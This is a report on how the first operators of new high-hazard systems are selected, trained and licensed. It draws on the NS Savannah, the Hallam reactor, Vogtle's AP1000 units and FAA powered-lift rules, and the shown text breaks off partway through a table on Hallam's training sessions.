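# Training and Certifying the First Operators of New High-Hazard Systems

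## Why the first operators are a special case

People who run dangerous machinery usually learn on a working machine, alongside an experienced operator. The first crew of a new kind of reactor, ship or aircraft has neither, yet it has to be competent on its first day. Designers, employers and regulators have dealt with this by bringing in people from older systems, writing courses from design documents, and letting trainees practice on simulators and related machines. The designer's own engineers often do the first teaching.

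The first operators of American nuclear plants trained under very different conditions from those who later replaced them. *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* (Denton, 1979), a paper for the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described how a plant in service replaced its operators. The plant chose people who had normally worked there for one and a half to two years in more junior operating jobs. They took at least 500 hours of lectures, spent three months observing the plant and handling its controls, and received tutoring from more experienced staff. Plants still under construction could not offer this apprenticeship, and more than half of their trainees had little or no nuclear experience when they started.

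For a time, federal rules required anyone taking the operating test before a reactor had first run to have extensive operating experience at a comparable facility, which presupposed an older plant. NRC staff worked around this by counting an approved training program as experience. In *Administration of Operating Tests Prior to Initial Criticality* (1984), a letter to every company then applying to operate a reactor, NRC told candidates without the actual experience to obtain an exemption.

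### Operators, novelty and permission

An operator is a person who directly controls a system while it runs, or who directs those who do. On a building site, the crane driver and the signaller who tells the driver when to lift are both operators. Similarly, in US reactors, the reactor operator handles the controls and the senior reactor operator directs that work. A high-hazard system is one whose failure can kill or injure many people or do comparable damage, such as a passenger ferry.

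"New" covers at least three situations, and they make different demands on training.

- The physics may be new to the operators, as it is for a cook who has only ever used a flame and now has a microwave oven.
- The physics may be familiar and the design new, as when a car maker replaces the knobs on the dashboard with a touchscreen.
- A known design may pass into new hands, as when a village gets its first fire engine, of a model that cities have run for years.

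The second and third situations can look alike to a trainee, but in the third, someone has already made the early mistakes and can answer questions about them.

Three terms for approval also have distinct meanings in this report. Qualification is an employer's finding that a person can do a defined job, as when a restaurant owner watches a new cook for a week and then leaves her alone at the grill. Certification, such as a first-aid certificate, is a formal statement by an employer, a vendor or an outside body that a person has met a stated standard. A license, such as a driver's license, is legal permission from a public authority, without which a person may not do the job. At a US reactor, the employer certifies that a candidate has completed its training, and the NRC then examines the candidate and grants or refuses the license. In aviation, the "certificate" that the Federal Aviation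 Administration (FAA) gives a pilot is legal permission to fly, so it is a license in the sense used here.

### What a reactor crew has to control

In a nuclear chain reaction, the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium absorbs a neutron and splits. This split, called fission, releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* defines a reactor as critical when each fission releases enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. Being critical is normal for a running reactor. At steady power, each fission leads on average to exactly one more. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance, and power rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

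Operators adjust reactivity largely with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods in slows the reaction, and pulling them out speeds it up. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat away to make steam. In an emergency, the operator or an automatic system can drive the rods in rapidly and shut the reactor down within moments. NRC's *Scram* calls this shutdown a "scram" or a "reactor trip".

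A scram stops fission but not all of the heat, because the fragments of the split atoms remain radioactive and keep producing heat (Touran, 2011). This decay heat falls off only slowly, so the crew must keep cooling the reactor after shutting it down. New operators from coal or oil plants have to unlearn the expectation that shutdown ends heat production, since a boiler gets no new heat once its fire is out.

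All of this begins to matter at fuel load, when nuclear fuel is first placed in the reactor. Before then, a mistake in the control room can wreck a pump, but the core holds no fuel to overheat. The regulator therefore ties its training and staffing requirements to fuel load. NRC regulations require a training program to be in place 18 months beforehand, and Power Magazine reported that the NRC would not allow fuel into the reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia until the plant had enough licensed operators.

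### Six steps, and what each one lacks

Preparing an operator for a hazardous job takes roughly the same steps in any industry, but on a new system each step lacks something it would have on an established one.

1. Select the people. Nobody has yet done the job well or badly, so a recruiter has no record of good operators against which to compare the candidates.
2. Analyze the job. The analyst cannot watch anyone at work, and the designers may still be changing the controls.
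3. Teach. Instructors must explain equipment that nobody has installed yet, using draft procedures and no history of breakdowns on that system.
4. Practice. Trainees have no real system to start up, and an early simulator can reproduce only what the designers predict that the system will do.
5. Examine. The examiner is new to the system too, and cannot watch the candidate run it.
6. Hand over. No outgoing crew is there to catch the new crew's mistakes.

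The NRC has acknowledged several of these gaps. Its *Licensing Process for New Reactor Operators* lists difficulties that include teaching systems before they are built, giving candidates practice in changing reactivity without a plant or a matching simulator, and meeting the usual guidance on candidates' experience. Examiners also had to learn the new reactor system. According to an ABC News report republished by ATD, an association for workplace trainers, the NRC was teaching it to its own staff while the first trainees at Vogtle were learning it.

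Some of the gaps depend on each other. Normally a licensed operator of the plant, or an instructor certified on it, tests whether its simulator behaves correctly. But at a new plant, no one can earn a license until an approved simulator exists. According to NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, the testing can instead be done by people whom the design's vendor has trained on the system and its draft procedures. They must know both well enough to carry out the procedures on the simulator and to notice when the simulator or the design is wrong. The vendor certifies these people, not the NRC. The process therefore starts with the designer's judgment of its own people, which is weaker assurance than a running plant has, though it is hard to see who else could make that judgment.

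Training the first operators too early also causes problems. The first operators for Vogtle's new units passed their NRC examination in 2016, after nearly four years of training, according to World Nuclear News' *First Vogtle operators licensed*. The company then expected the first unit to enter service in June 2019. Fuel loading began on October 14, 2022, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Georgia Power begins fuel load for first new U.S. nuclear units*, about six years after the examination. A US reactor operator's license also becomes inactive unless the holder regularly works shifts in a licensed position. In 2026 NRC staff recalled an earlier plant where licensed operators could not work these shifts because the plant was unfinished and the control room had no power. The staff complained that an industry training plan for advanced reactors still lacked a solution to this problem.

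### Four first crews

The *Savannah*, the world's first nuclear merchant ship, went to sea in 1962 as a demonstration of peaceful nuclear power and, according to the US Maritime Administration's *N.S. Savannah History*, ended its service as an ordinary cargo ship by 1970. According to GlobalSecurity.org's *NS Savannah*, its first engineers trained in classrooms, at land reactors, on a simulator and aboard Navy submarines while the shipyard was still building the ship.

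Hallam, in Nebraska, was a 75-megawatt power reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Its designer trained the local power company's staff, and Atomics International's *Training of Consumers Public Power District Personnel* (1963) assumed from the start that many of them had little or no experience with reactors.

Vogtle units 3 and 4 are AP1000s, a water-cooled Westinghouse design. NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3* notes that unit 3 was the first AP1000 in the United States. Operators at both units sit at computer terminals facing a wall of large screens, instead of using the hand switches and analog meters found in older control rooms.

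Powered-lift aircraft take off and land vertically like helicopters and cruise on wings like airplanes. When the FAA wrote its rules for their pilots, *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024), no powered-lift aircraft with an approved design was in civil operation.

| Case | What was new | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| *Savannah* | A reactor in a merchant ship, with marine engineers to run it | Land reactors and Navy nuclear submarines |
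| Hallam | A sodium-cooled power station, with staff from conventional steam plants | A smaller sodium reactor at the designer's site |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | A design new to the country, with an almost wholly digital control room | Older US water-cooled reactors; AP1000s closer to completion in China |
| Powered-lift | A civil category of aircraft with its own pilot ratings | Helicopters, airplanes and military powered-lift |

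The right-hand column has an entry in every row. The physics of fission was new to the *Savannah*'s engineers and to most of Hallam's staff, but other people had worked with it for years and could teach it. None of the four crews faced a phenomenon that nobody had controlled before. The sample therefore lacks the hardest kind of novelty, and methods that relied on borrowing from a similar system may help little where no similar system exists.

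How much a similar existing system helps varies. For new water-cooled reactors, the NRC estimated that about 97 percent of the general fundamentals in its existing catalogs of operator knowledge still applied, and that the changes were mainly in digital controls. The FAA reached nearly the opposite conclusion about powered-lift aircraft. The designs differed so much, and the agency had so little operating data, that it declined to group them into classes and requires a pilot in command to earn a separate rating for each type. The agency described powered-lift as the first completely new category of civil aircraft since helicopters in the 1940s, according to AFM.aero's *US Aviation Regulator FAA Announces Final Rule for Pilot Certification* (2024).

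These cases are worth close study because the people responsible had to put their plans in writing before the system ran. The *Savannah*'s reactor builder, Babcock and Wilcox, devoted a volume of the ship's safety report to crew training, *Nuclear Merchant Ship Reactor. Final Safeguards Report. Volume V. Crew Training*. Hallam's designer recorded the subjects and hours of its courses. Records like these show what the trainers did and often why, which most workplaces don't document as fully.

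These cases are much poorer evidence that the training worked. All four are American projects that happened to leave good records, so they are not a random sample, and a first crew that failed badly at an obscure plant might have left no records. Three of the four are nuclear and share a regulator, since the NRC inherited its role from the Atomic Energy Commission, which arranged reactor training for the *Savannah*'s officers and examined Hallam's operators. If the three used the same method, that may only be because officials passed it on. Much of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Atomics International designed Hallam's reactor, ran the courses and wrote the account of them. University of Lynchburg's *New historical marker honors university's connection with nuclear history* (2019), on the college that taught the *Savannah*'s engineers, was written for the unveiling of a roadside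 plaque.

No one ran the same system with a crew trained in another way, so there is nothing to compare the results with, and the operating records are short. *The short life of the Hallam plant* (Hampshire, 2024) puts Hallam's whole working life at 6,271 hours over about 15 months. If serious operator errors occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which stays above 5 percent as long as *r* is below about 3/*T*. Even if Hallam's operators made no serious errors, then, their record would have been compatible, at the usual 95 percent standard, with one every 2,090 hours or so, or about three months of running. Powered-lift air taxis have even less of a record. *The year in eVTOLs* (AIN, December 2026) reported that no electric air taxi had yet won FAA approval of its design, and that the year had brought routes but no paying passengers.

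## Selecting the first operators

Under US guidance for reactors already in operation, a new reactor operator should have three years of power plant experience, including at least one year at the plant where they will work. No candidate can meet that condition at a plant still under construction, so employers and regulators accept other evidence that a person will do the job well.

Employers cannot require the first operators of a new system to have experience running it, so they have used four substitutes. A degree in engineering or physics suggests that a candidate can understand what is happening in a reactor core, but it is a poor guide to how the candidate will behave when an alarm sounds. An aptitude test estimates how quickly someone will learn. Candidates who have worked at a similar plant bring control-room habits, some of which may be wrong for the new one. Employers can also put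 novices alongside veterans and count the crew's combined years of experience, but this helps only if the novices listen to the veterans.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Template for an Industry Training Program Description* (2009) combined all of these except the aptitude test. The institute is the US nuclear industry's trade association, and the industry knows the document as NEI 06-13A. Its rules for selection, which the NRC approved in December 2008, cover cold licenses, meaning those that operators earn before their plant first runs. A candidate for reactor operator needs only a high school diploma. A candidate for senior reactor operator needs one of the following:

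- an earlier license as an operator or senior operator at a working nuclear plant
- a bachelor's degree in engineering or science
- two years in a military job equivalent to reactor operator
- experience as an instructor certified at the senior operator's level, which the NRC judges case by case.

A new engineering graduate who has never worked in a power station can start training alongside a former submarine reactor operator who never went to college. The graduate must also spend at least six weeks observing a working nuclear control room or take a simulator course.

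### The Navy and the utilities in 1979

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted after its crew misread what was happening. The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked their staff to compare the training of commercial operators with the Navy's. According to Denton, the main difference was that the Navy selected the officers and sailors for its reactors itself, while the NRC offered guidance and left the choice to each utility.

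Admiral Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, described the Navy's methods to a House subcommittee that May. He had run its reactor program for about thirty years. Wegner (1980), in *Power Plant Staffing*, then set those methods beside commercial practice in a report for the NRC. The three accounts give these entry standards:

| | Navy officers | Navy enlisted operators | Utility operators and senior operators |
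|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Naval Academy and civilian colleges | High school graduates recruited for the program | The utility's conventional power stations |
| Schooling | Four-year degree, with a year of calculus and a year of calculus-based physics | High school, with at least a C in a year of algebra | High school or equivalent |
| Tests | Written mathematics and physics for about two-thirds of candidates | Written tests of general aptitude, mathematics and science | At the utility's discretion |
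| Final choice | Rickover, after interviews | The Navy | The utility |

The Navy also considered candidates' conduct. A serious offense disqualified a candidate, and frequent traffic violations could too if they suggested recklessness. The Navy could overlook a few experiments with marijuana before enlistment, but anyone who used drugs afterwards permanently lost reactor duty.

Every officer candidate traveled to Washington, where several of Rickover's senior staff interviewed him before Rickover did. Many senior naval officers wanted Rickover to abolish these interviews, publish academic requirements, admit everyone who met them, and let the course eliminate the weak. Rickover refused, saying that college grades had lost much of their meaning and that interviewers could spot some candidates with good grades who would fail, which saved the Navy the cost of training them. He also said that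 other candidates would pass the academic work easily and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea.

The Navy could have admitted some of the candidates its interviewers doubted and used their grades to check whether the interviewers could predict failure. Judgments of fitness to take charge are much harder to check, because the people Rickover turned away never ran a reactor. Even after this screening, about one-third of those who started the Navy's nuclear training did not finish, according to Wegner, who attributed this to strict standards. The Navy could accept these losses because a sailor who failed the nuclear courses could go straight to an engineering job on a conventional ship.

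The Navy chose its first nuclear crews from officers and sailors in the existing fleet who had engineering experience at sea. Rickover told Congress that he knew this was not the best way to find officers but had no choice. The Navy began recruiting high school graduates directly in 1957 and new college graduates in 1960, when the fleet could no longer supply enough experienced people. By 1979 more than 95 percent of officers entering the program came straight from the Naval Academy or civilian colleges. A company that copied the Navy's 1979 standards for its first crew would lack the decades of experience that the Navy's program could by then teach from.

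Accounts of what the utilities did are less consistent. Denton reported that many used tests to judge whether a person was suited to nuclear training, but did not say how many. Wegner found nothing comparable to the Navy's tests and noted that some union agreements prohibited such testing, but he had documents from only three utilities and visited no plants. He also reported that many utilities accepted service in the Navy's nuclear program as sufficient proof of ability. Because the Navy could not release a person's record without consent, a utility could unknowingly hire someone whom the Navy had removed from reactor duty. Wegner wanted applicants to sign a waiver that would open their records.

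Even so, Wegner thought the utilities' training was a more serious weakness than their selection. The Navy required the officers in charge of its reactors to hold degrees, but he opposed requiring the same of every shift supervisor because it would close the main path of promotion for reactor operators and might deter good applicants. He instead proposed adding a graduate engineer to each shift, with the authority to order the plant into a safe condition in an emergency.

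Denton and Wegner both took their description of the Navy from Rickover's testimony, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own account. Rickover's program had gone 26 years without a reactor accident, but he did not credit selection alone, and he warned Congress against adopting the parts of his program it liked and dropping the parts that were too hard. His reactors also had unusually cautious designs, and nobody can tell from the record how much selection contributed.

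### Counting a crew's experience

A utility with too few experienced people can spread them across its crews. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2009 rules, the members of each crew must together have more than six years of nuclear experience and more than thirteen years of power plant experience during the plant's first year of operation. The power plant years are unweighted, so a year at a coal plant counts as much as a year at a reactor. The nuclear years are weighted, with some of the weights given below, and must come from more than one person.

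| Experience | Credit for each month | Most that one person can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed operator, same type of water-cooled reactor | 1 month | No limit |
| Licensed operator, the other main type of water-cooled reactor | 0.75 | No limit |
| Navy reactor operator or supervisor on watch | 0.5 | 36 months |
| Testing a nuclear plant's equipment before operation | 0.75 | 12 months |
| Practice on a simulator of the plant itself | 5 | 12 months |
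| Classes for the license | 0.25 | 9 months |
| Bachelor's degree in a technical subject | Fixed credit | 24 months |

Most of the weights for work reflect how many tasks two jobs have in common. About half of a Navy reactor operator's tasks resemble those at a commercial plant, so six years at sea count as three. This treats every task as equally important, but the commercial-plant tasks that a Navy operator has never done may include those that matter most in an accident. The weight for simulator training is based instead on an industry analysis, which found that trainees on a simulator go through about 400 times as many activities as operators do in the same time in a working control room. The institute credited each month on a simulator as five months of experience, without showing how it got from 400 to five.

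These credits make the nuclear total easier to reach than it looks. Suppose five trainees have never worked at a running plant. Each spends about ten and a half weeks on the simulator, which earns 12 months of credit, and six months testing the new plant's equipment, which earns 4.5. Together they have 82.5 months, or nearly seven years, which satisfies the six-year rule, but they can count at most two and a half years toward the thirteen-year rule. The institute also required each crew to include a senior reactor operator who had already done that job for six months, or to have an experienced adviser on shift. The thirteen-year rule and this requirement do much more than the six-year rule to prevent a utility from fielding a crew of novices.

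### The dispute over advanced reactors

The industry has since proposed separate rules for advanced reactors, a loose term for newer designs, many of them small or cooled by something other than water. NRC's *Request for Review and Meeting to Discuss Draft NEI Draft Technical Report* (December 2023) concerns a draft of this proposal, NEI 23-01. In 2026, NRC staff wrote sixteen comments on the second revision of NEI 23-01 to discuss with the industry at a public meeting.

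Revision 2 sets a crew's nuclear experience at 1.2 years multiplied by the number of crew members, up from the industry's earlier proposal of 24 months for the whole crew. The table compares the new formula with the 2009 rules.

| Crew size | Nuclear experience, 2009 rule | Nuclear experience, Revision 2 | Any power plant, 2009 rule | Any power plant, Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 6 years | 3.6 years | More than 13 years | No requirement |
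| 5 | More than 6 years | 6 years | More than 13 years | No requirement |
| 8 | More than 6 years | 9.6 years | More than 13 years | No requirement |

The industry may have derived the figure of 1.2 years per operator by dividing the old nuclear rule's total of six years by a crew of five. The new formula requires more than the old rule for crews larger than five and 40 percent less for a crew of three. This makes some sense, since the old rule required an average of two years from each member of a crew of three but only nine months from each member of a crew of eight. But a small crew also has fewer people to notice a colleague's mistake, which is a reason to require more of each member.

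The 3.6 years counts only nuclear experience, while the old thirteen counted experience of any kind, so the difference does not mean that the industry wants to cut experience by almost three-quarters. Revision 2 has dropped the thirteen-year rule, and the NRC staff objected that the industry had not discussed why advanced reactors could do without it. Dropping the rule could matter a great deal. If the industry keeps the 2009 credits, each of the five trainees described earlier brings 16.5 months of nuclear experience, and the formula requires only 14.4 months per person. A crew made up entirely of such newcomers would then meet the formula, whatever its size.

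The staff also objected to the experience that Revision 2 would accept from individual candidates for senior reactor operator. A former certified instructor would need 18 months in that role, whereas the staff said that the industry's training academy and NEI 06-13A both required four years. The 2009 text of NEI 06-13A contains no such figure and leaves instructors to the NRC's case-by-case judgment, so the old rule may have been less strict than the staff implied. A candidate from a coal or gas plant would need 18 months, the same as one from a nuclear plant. Other industry standards require 27 to 36 months of non-nuclear experience, or require that the job was comparable to a licensed operator's. The staff found no stated reason for either reduction.

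Reactor operators would need no power-plant experience before training. Newcomers could make up for their lack of experience with a six-week course, six weeks of testing in the new control room, or six weeks observing crews at an operating nuclear plant "of like design". The staff asked what that phrase meant. There may be no such plant for the first reactor of its kind.

The sharpest disagreement is about education. Revision 2 would let a person with no nuclear experience and no college education train as a senior reactor operator if they passed a technical aptitude test and a leadership assessment. The staff replied that an NRC-endorsed industry standard calls for a four-year technical degree in such cases. They also cited the Commission's August 1989 policy on the education of senior reactor operators and shift supervisors. Neither the standard nor the policy is a regulation, so the industry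 may propose an alternative but must justify it.

The industry gave two reasons for the new route. The first, by the staff's account, was that the industry expects training for advanced reactors to teach candidates all the engineering they need to operate the plant. The staff answered that they could not confirm this without knowing more about the courses and about what the operators would do. The second was that the industry wanted to admit capable people from other process plants who had stopped studying after high school. The staff replied that another part of Revision 2 already admits people with such experience. If the staff are right, the new route would mainly serve candidates with no plant experience, rather than the people the industry described.

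The staff complained more generally that the industry had not used a systematic method, such as deriving the requirements from an analysis of the job. They said they could consider a two-year technical degree for inexperienced candidates if a proper evaluation supported it. Asking for an evaluation seems reasonable, although the older numbers look fairly arbitrary too. A degree has never been essential to the job. In 2008 the NRC accepted high school graduates as senior operators if they had held a license or done equivalent military work, so the degree was a substitute for experience. Revision 2 would let some candidates enter with neither a degree nor experience, and their selection would depend on the two assessments.

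### How well aptitude tests predict

Wegner reported that the Navy had used tests of this type for more than 25 years, with "good correlation" between test results and results in nuclear training. He did not give a coefficient or the number of trainees, and he did not report whether high scorers later ran reactors better, which is what an employer most needs to know.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the Navy's figure was 0.5. Squaring it gives 0.25, so differences in test scores would account for a quarter of the variation in training grades, and effort, health, teaching and everything else would account for the rest. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, one-third of the people in the top half on the test would still finish in the bottom half of the class. Such a test is worth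 giving to a thousand recruits because selecting by score raises the average grade, but it is much weaker grounds for trusting a particular person with a control room.

The coefficient also depends on whom the researcher counts. The Navy could compare scores with grades only for the people it had admitted, and their scores varied less than those of all applicants. If admission halves the spread of scores, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants falls to about 0.28 among those admitted. A reader cannot tell how strong the relation was without knowing which group Wegner meant.

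The first plant of a new design would have too few operators to establish how well its selection tests predict performance. If it had thirty operators and found a correlation of 0.5 between their test scores and their examination results, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73. Serious operating errors are too rare to use instead of examination results. The company would have to rely on results from other plants and assume that the operators' work there is similar, which is uncertain for a new kind of reactor.

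## Working out what each role must learn

Once an employer has chosen its first operators, it has to decide what each of them must be able to do. Nobody is doing the job yet, so the trainer can't observe it and relies on the designers' documents and the opinions of people who have operated similar systems.

### Five steps from job to course

The US nuclear industry plans its courses by the systems approach to training, in which trainers derive the objectives, the teaching and the tests from an analysis of the job, then correct them by results. The work usually falls into five steps:

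1. Analysis. The trainers list the tasks in the job and decide which ones need training.
2. Design. For each of those tasks they write a learning objective, which states what the trainee must do, under what conditions and how well. They also decide how to test it.
3. Development. They write the lessons, handouts and simulator exercises.
4. Implementation. Instructors teach and test the trainees.
5. Evaluation. The trainers find out how well people do the job afterwards and correct the earlier steps.

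A driving school working this way would first decide that learners must be able to park on a hill, then write down what counts as doing it properly, and only then plan the lesson. An instructor who writes the test last tends to test whatever the course covered.

The Nuclear Energy Institute applied this method to new plants in NEI 06-13A, the industry template that also contains the rules on crew experience. In the fifth step, evaluation, supervisors judge how trainees perform at work, trainees judge whether the course was useful, and an education specialist judges the teaching. Before a plant starts up, supervisors have little reactor operation to judge, so the evaluation depends mostly on the trainees and the specialist, who can tell whether a lesson was clear but not whether it prepared anyone to run the plant.

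### Rating tasks that nobody performs yet

A power plant involves more tasks than any course could cover, so analysts rate each one for difficulty, importance and frequency, often on a scale from one to five. The scores below are invented examples for a reactor like the *Savannah*'s.

| Task | Difficulty | Importance | Frequency | Product | Sensible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log routine temperatures | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Show it once on the job |
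| Take a sample of the reactor's cooling water | 3 | 3 | 5 | 45 | Teach it in the first course |
| Start the reactor | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 | Teach it, then practice regularly |
| Respond to the failure of a cooling pump | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | Teach it, then practice regularly |

Multiplying the scores would wrongly rank the pump failure well below the water sample. People who do a task every day stay good at it without further training, but they forget how to do one that comes up every few years. Analysts therefore tend to use the ratings as a series of questions. A task that is difficult, important and rare goes into both the first course and regular refresher training.

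On a new system, the ratings for a task's frequency, difficulty and importance are all estimates. If the task is responding to a pump failure in a reactor, frequency is a forecast of how often the pump will fail, and difficulty depends on a control panel that nobody has used in real operation. Importance is probably the most reliable of the three, because the designers can calculate what happens to the reactor if the operator does nothing.

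In 2023, NRC staff said that, in place of observation, they expect the plant's owner to analyze the tasks for normal running, faults and emergencies, including any that arise from running several reactors together. The designers need the same analysis for the control room. Experts, some of whom must have worked at an operating reactor, then decide which systems and procedures to include and rate each item for its importance to safe operation. The staff wanted them to consider more than the equipment that protects the reactor core.

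The result is a knowledge and abilities catalog, a rated list of what an operator must know and be able to do. Each entry must correspond to a subject in the federal licensing rules. Examiners draw a representative sample of questions from the catalog. The NRC publishes catalogs for established designs. The owner of a new design can write its own, even as a database printout, if the NRC approves how the owner compiled it and spot-checks the entries.

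Analysts also need procedures, which at this stage exist only as drafts. The NRC staff wanted two reviews of any draft used in an examination, one to check its format and its agreement with the plant's safety limits, and another to check that its steps would operate the equipment correctly. The plant's managers then approve it.

Trainees can help with this. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's template, those seeking a license before the plant runs spend at least six months on practical work. They must take part in testing the plant's equipment, and they can write procedures or verify the task analysis, the list from which examiners will later draw their questions. A trainee who tested a valve last week is well placed to notice if the list omits it, but a newcomer to reactors is much less likely to notice that the list leaves out an emergency.

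The *Savannah*'s trainers had similar material to work from around 1960. Babcock and Wilcox's *Nuclear Merchant Ship Reactor. Final Safeguards Report. Volume III* includes sample procedures for starting the reactor and for responding to a loss of all alternating current on the main electrical supply. *Nuclear Merchant Ship Reactor Final Safeguards Report. Volume 4* contains job descriptions and the subjects for licensing.

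### One task, from analysis to test

On the *Savannah*, for example, four pumps drove cooling water through the reactor. According to *The Nuclear Ship Savannah*, a 1960 safety booklet from the U.S. Department of Commerce, the failure of one pump set off an alarm, and the failure of all four caused an automatic scram. A scram drove the control rods fully in within 1.6 seconds, and nobody could stop it once it had begun.

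The operator also had a gentler option called a fast insertion, in which electric motors pushed the rods in at 15 inches a minute. At that speed, the rods took about four minutes to travel the full 60-inch height of the fuel. A fast insertion reduced the power and gave the operator a chance to correct the fault without shutting down completely.

A trainer could take the task through the first two steps like this, with invented time limits and scores:

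- **Task:** Respond to the failure of one cooling pump while the reactor is producing power. On hearing the alarm, the operator identifies the pump, checks temperature and flow, decides whether to reduce power, and tells the supervisor.
- **Rating:** Difficulty 4, importance 5, frequency 1, so the task needs regular practice.
- **Catalog entries:** Knowledge of which pump failures cause an automatic scram. Ability to reduce power by fast insertion.
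- **Objective:** With the reactor at 80 percent power and the alarm procedure to hand, the trainee identifies the failed pump and, if the temperature passes the procedure's limit, starts a fast insertion within one minute and without prompting.
- **Written question:** "One of the four pumps stops. What does the safety system do without the operator?"
- **Practical test:** An instructor stops one pump on a simulator without warning and marks each action against the objective.

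The right answer to the written question is that the system sounds an alarm and leaves the reactor running. A trainee who expects a scram might wait at the panel for one that won't happen. The practical test is still necessary because someone can know the answer and still act too slowly.

The booklet covers the failure of one pump and of all four, but not of two or three. The designers presumably knew what would happen in those cases, but the booklet was written for the public, so a trainer working from it would have had to ask them. Writing objectives tends to expose gaps like this, because nobody can state the correct action without knowing what the machine will do.

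### Tasks the designers did not foresee

The method cannot detect tasks missing from the analysis. Examiners can draw questions only from the catalog, so a whole crew could score full marks and still be unprepared for a task the catalog omits.

Herbert Phelps sailed on the *Savannah* for ten years. In *Sailing On The NS Savannah* (2012), he writes that the ship once pitched so heavily in a major hurricane that an instrument falsely signaled a low level, which scrammed the reactor. The crew used the diesel generators to power a small emergency motor, which helped keep the ship headed into the wind.

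The designers had foreseen that the reactor might fail at sea. They fitted the emergency motor for this reason, and the crew could couple it to the propeller in under two minutes. They may not have foreseen the false signal. The Department of Commerce listed seven conditions that would scram the reactor automatically, and a low level was not among them, although the designers may have added it later. Experts from land reactors would also have been unlikely to raise the problem, because a power station doesn't pitch like a ship.

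The NRC staff's advice to look beyond the equipment that protects the core would have helped here, because an analyst who followed it would have listed the diesel generators and the emergency motor. A crew trained on those could have coped with losing the reactor, whatever had caused the scram. Training people to recover from a lost function prepares them for more surprises than training them for each cause, but someone must still have identified that function beforehand.

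### The *Savannah*'s curricula

The *Savannah*'s trainers taught the people who would run the reactor separately from those who would command the ship. *NS Savannah*, GlobalSecurity.org's history of the ship, gives these details:

| | First engineers | Second engineers | Ship's masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Start | September 1958 | About April 1959 | May 1959 |
| Background | Licensed marine engineers | College graduates | Licensed masters |
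| Classes | 31 weeks | 24 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Field training | 30 weeks | 30 weeks | Length not stated |

Babcock and Wilcox also described separate programs for the senior deck officers, the engineer officers and other personnel, so there is good evidence that training was divided this way. The numbers of weeks are less reliable because they come from GlobalSecurity.org, a secondary source.

The first engineers reviewed mathematics, physics and chemistry before learning the basics of nuclear technology. The second group were graduates, so they had seven fewer weeks of classes, a reduction of nearly a quarter. But both groups spent the same 30 weeks in the field at reactors under the Atomic Energy Commission, including a land-based prototype of a large ship's reactor in Idaho and a boiling-water reactor at Vallecitos, California. Each engineer had to complete at least four startups and shutdowns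 before going to sea in a nuclear submarine to gain experience standing watch.

If the field training followed directly, the first group finished this part after 61 weeks, in late 1959, and the second after 54 weeks, in the spring of 1960. The government did not accept the ship until May 1962. The engineers spent part of the interval training aboard the *Savannah* at the shipyard in Camden, New Jersey.

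The masters' classes were less technical and spent more time on managing the reactor, emergency procedures, control of personnel, damage control and health physics (protecting people from radiation). The masters then also went to land reactors and nuclear submarines. This division seems sensible, because a master had to know how long the ship might be without its main power after a scram and when to keep people out of a compartment, but he did not need to calculate reactivity.

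According to Phelps, each four-hour watch in the engine room consisted of a control room supervisor, a reactor operator, a steam plant operator and an auxiliary plant operator. With three watches taking turns, as is usual at sea, the ship needed twelve people for these jobs. The 23 engineers trained in the first two groups were enough to fill the jobs nearly twice, if they all stayed.

### Hallam's curricula

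At Hallam, Atomics International, which designed the plant, gave nearly the same course to everyone. Thirty people from the power company attended the first program in 1960, while the plant was under construction. Atomics International wanted the staff to learn the hazards, understand the plant's equipment, and know the basics of nuclear physics, instruments and reactor terms. It assumed that each trainee had once passed high school algebra and could relearn it with a short review.

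The program had 14 subjects, with these hours:

| Subject | Supervisors and engineers | Operators and technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mathematics and physics | 0 | 60 |
| Atomic and nuclear physics | 120 | 100 |
| Basic instrumentation | 120 | 120 |
| Plant components and fluid systems | 60 | 100 |
| Plant instruments and controls | 60 | 60 |
| Small training reactor | 80 | 80 |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment | 320 | 200 |
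| Safeguards and accident studies | 36 | 36 |
| Field trips | 28 | 28 |
| Health physics | 12 | 12 |
| Facilities for handling components | 20 | 20 |
| Plant electrical systems | 20 | 20 |
| Further study of plant instruments | 20 | 20 |
| Loading the core | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | **920** | **880** |

The two groups' hours differed in only four subjects, and they had 780 hours in common. The operators and technicians spent 60 more hours on basic mathematics and physics, and 40 more on the plant's equipment. The supervisors and engineers spent 20 more hours on nuclear physics, and 120 more at the Sodium Reactor Experiment, the designer's smaller sodium-cooled reactor in California. Both groups spent more than twice as long on field trips as on health physics.

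The oddest of these choices was to give more reactor time to supervisors than to the operators who would handle the controls. Supervisors may have needed a broader understanding to deal with faults that the procedures did not cover. But the designer had grouped people partly by availability, so the difference may not reflect any careful study of their jobs.

Hallam's training differed most by role in how long staff stayed in California. The plant superintendent spent a year and a half there. Two performance engineers, the chemical engineer, the health physicist and the maintenance supervisor each stayed an extra six weeks, and the electronics specialist and three shift supervisors each stayed an extra three weeks.

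The second program ran from September 1961 to February 1963 and prepared people for the Atomic Energy Commission's operator examinations. It was designed mainly to cover every subject in the Commission's licensing rules. The trainers therefore started from the examination. Under the systems approach, they would have started from the job and derived both the course and the examination from it. The difference matters less if the examination reflects the job well, but no one could check that yet because no one had operated a plant like Hallam's.

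The trainers taught the program three times because there were too many people for one class and the plant was being tested at the same time.

| Session | Lectures | Practice on the plant | Total | Examination |
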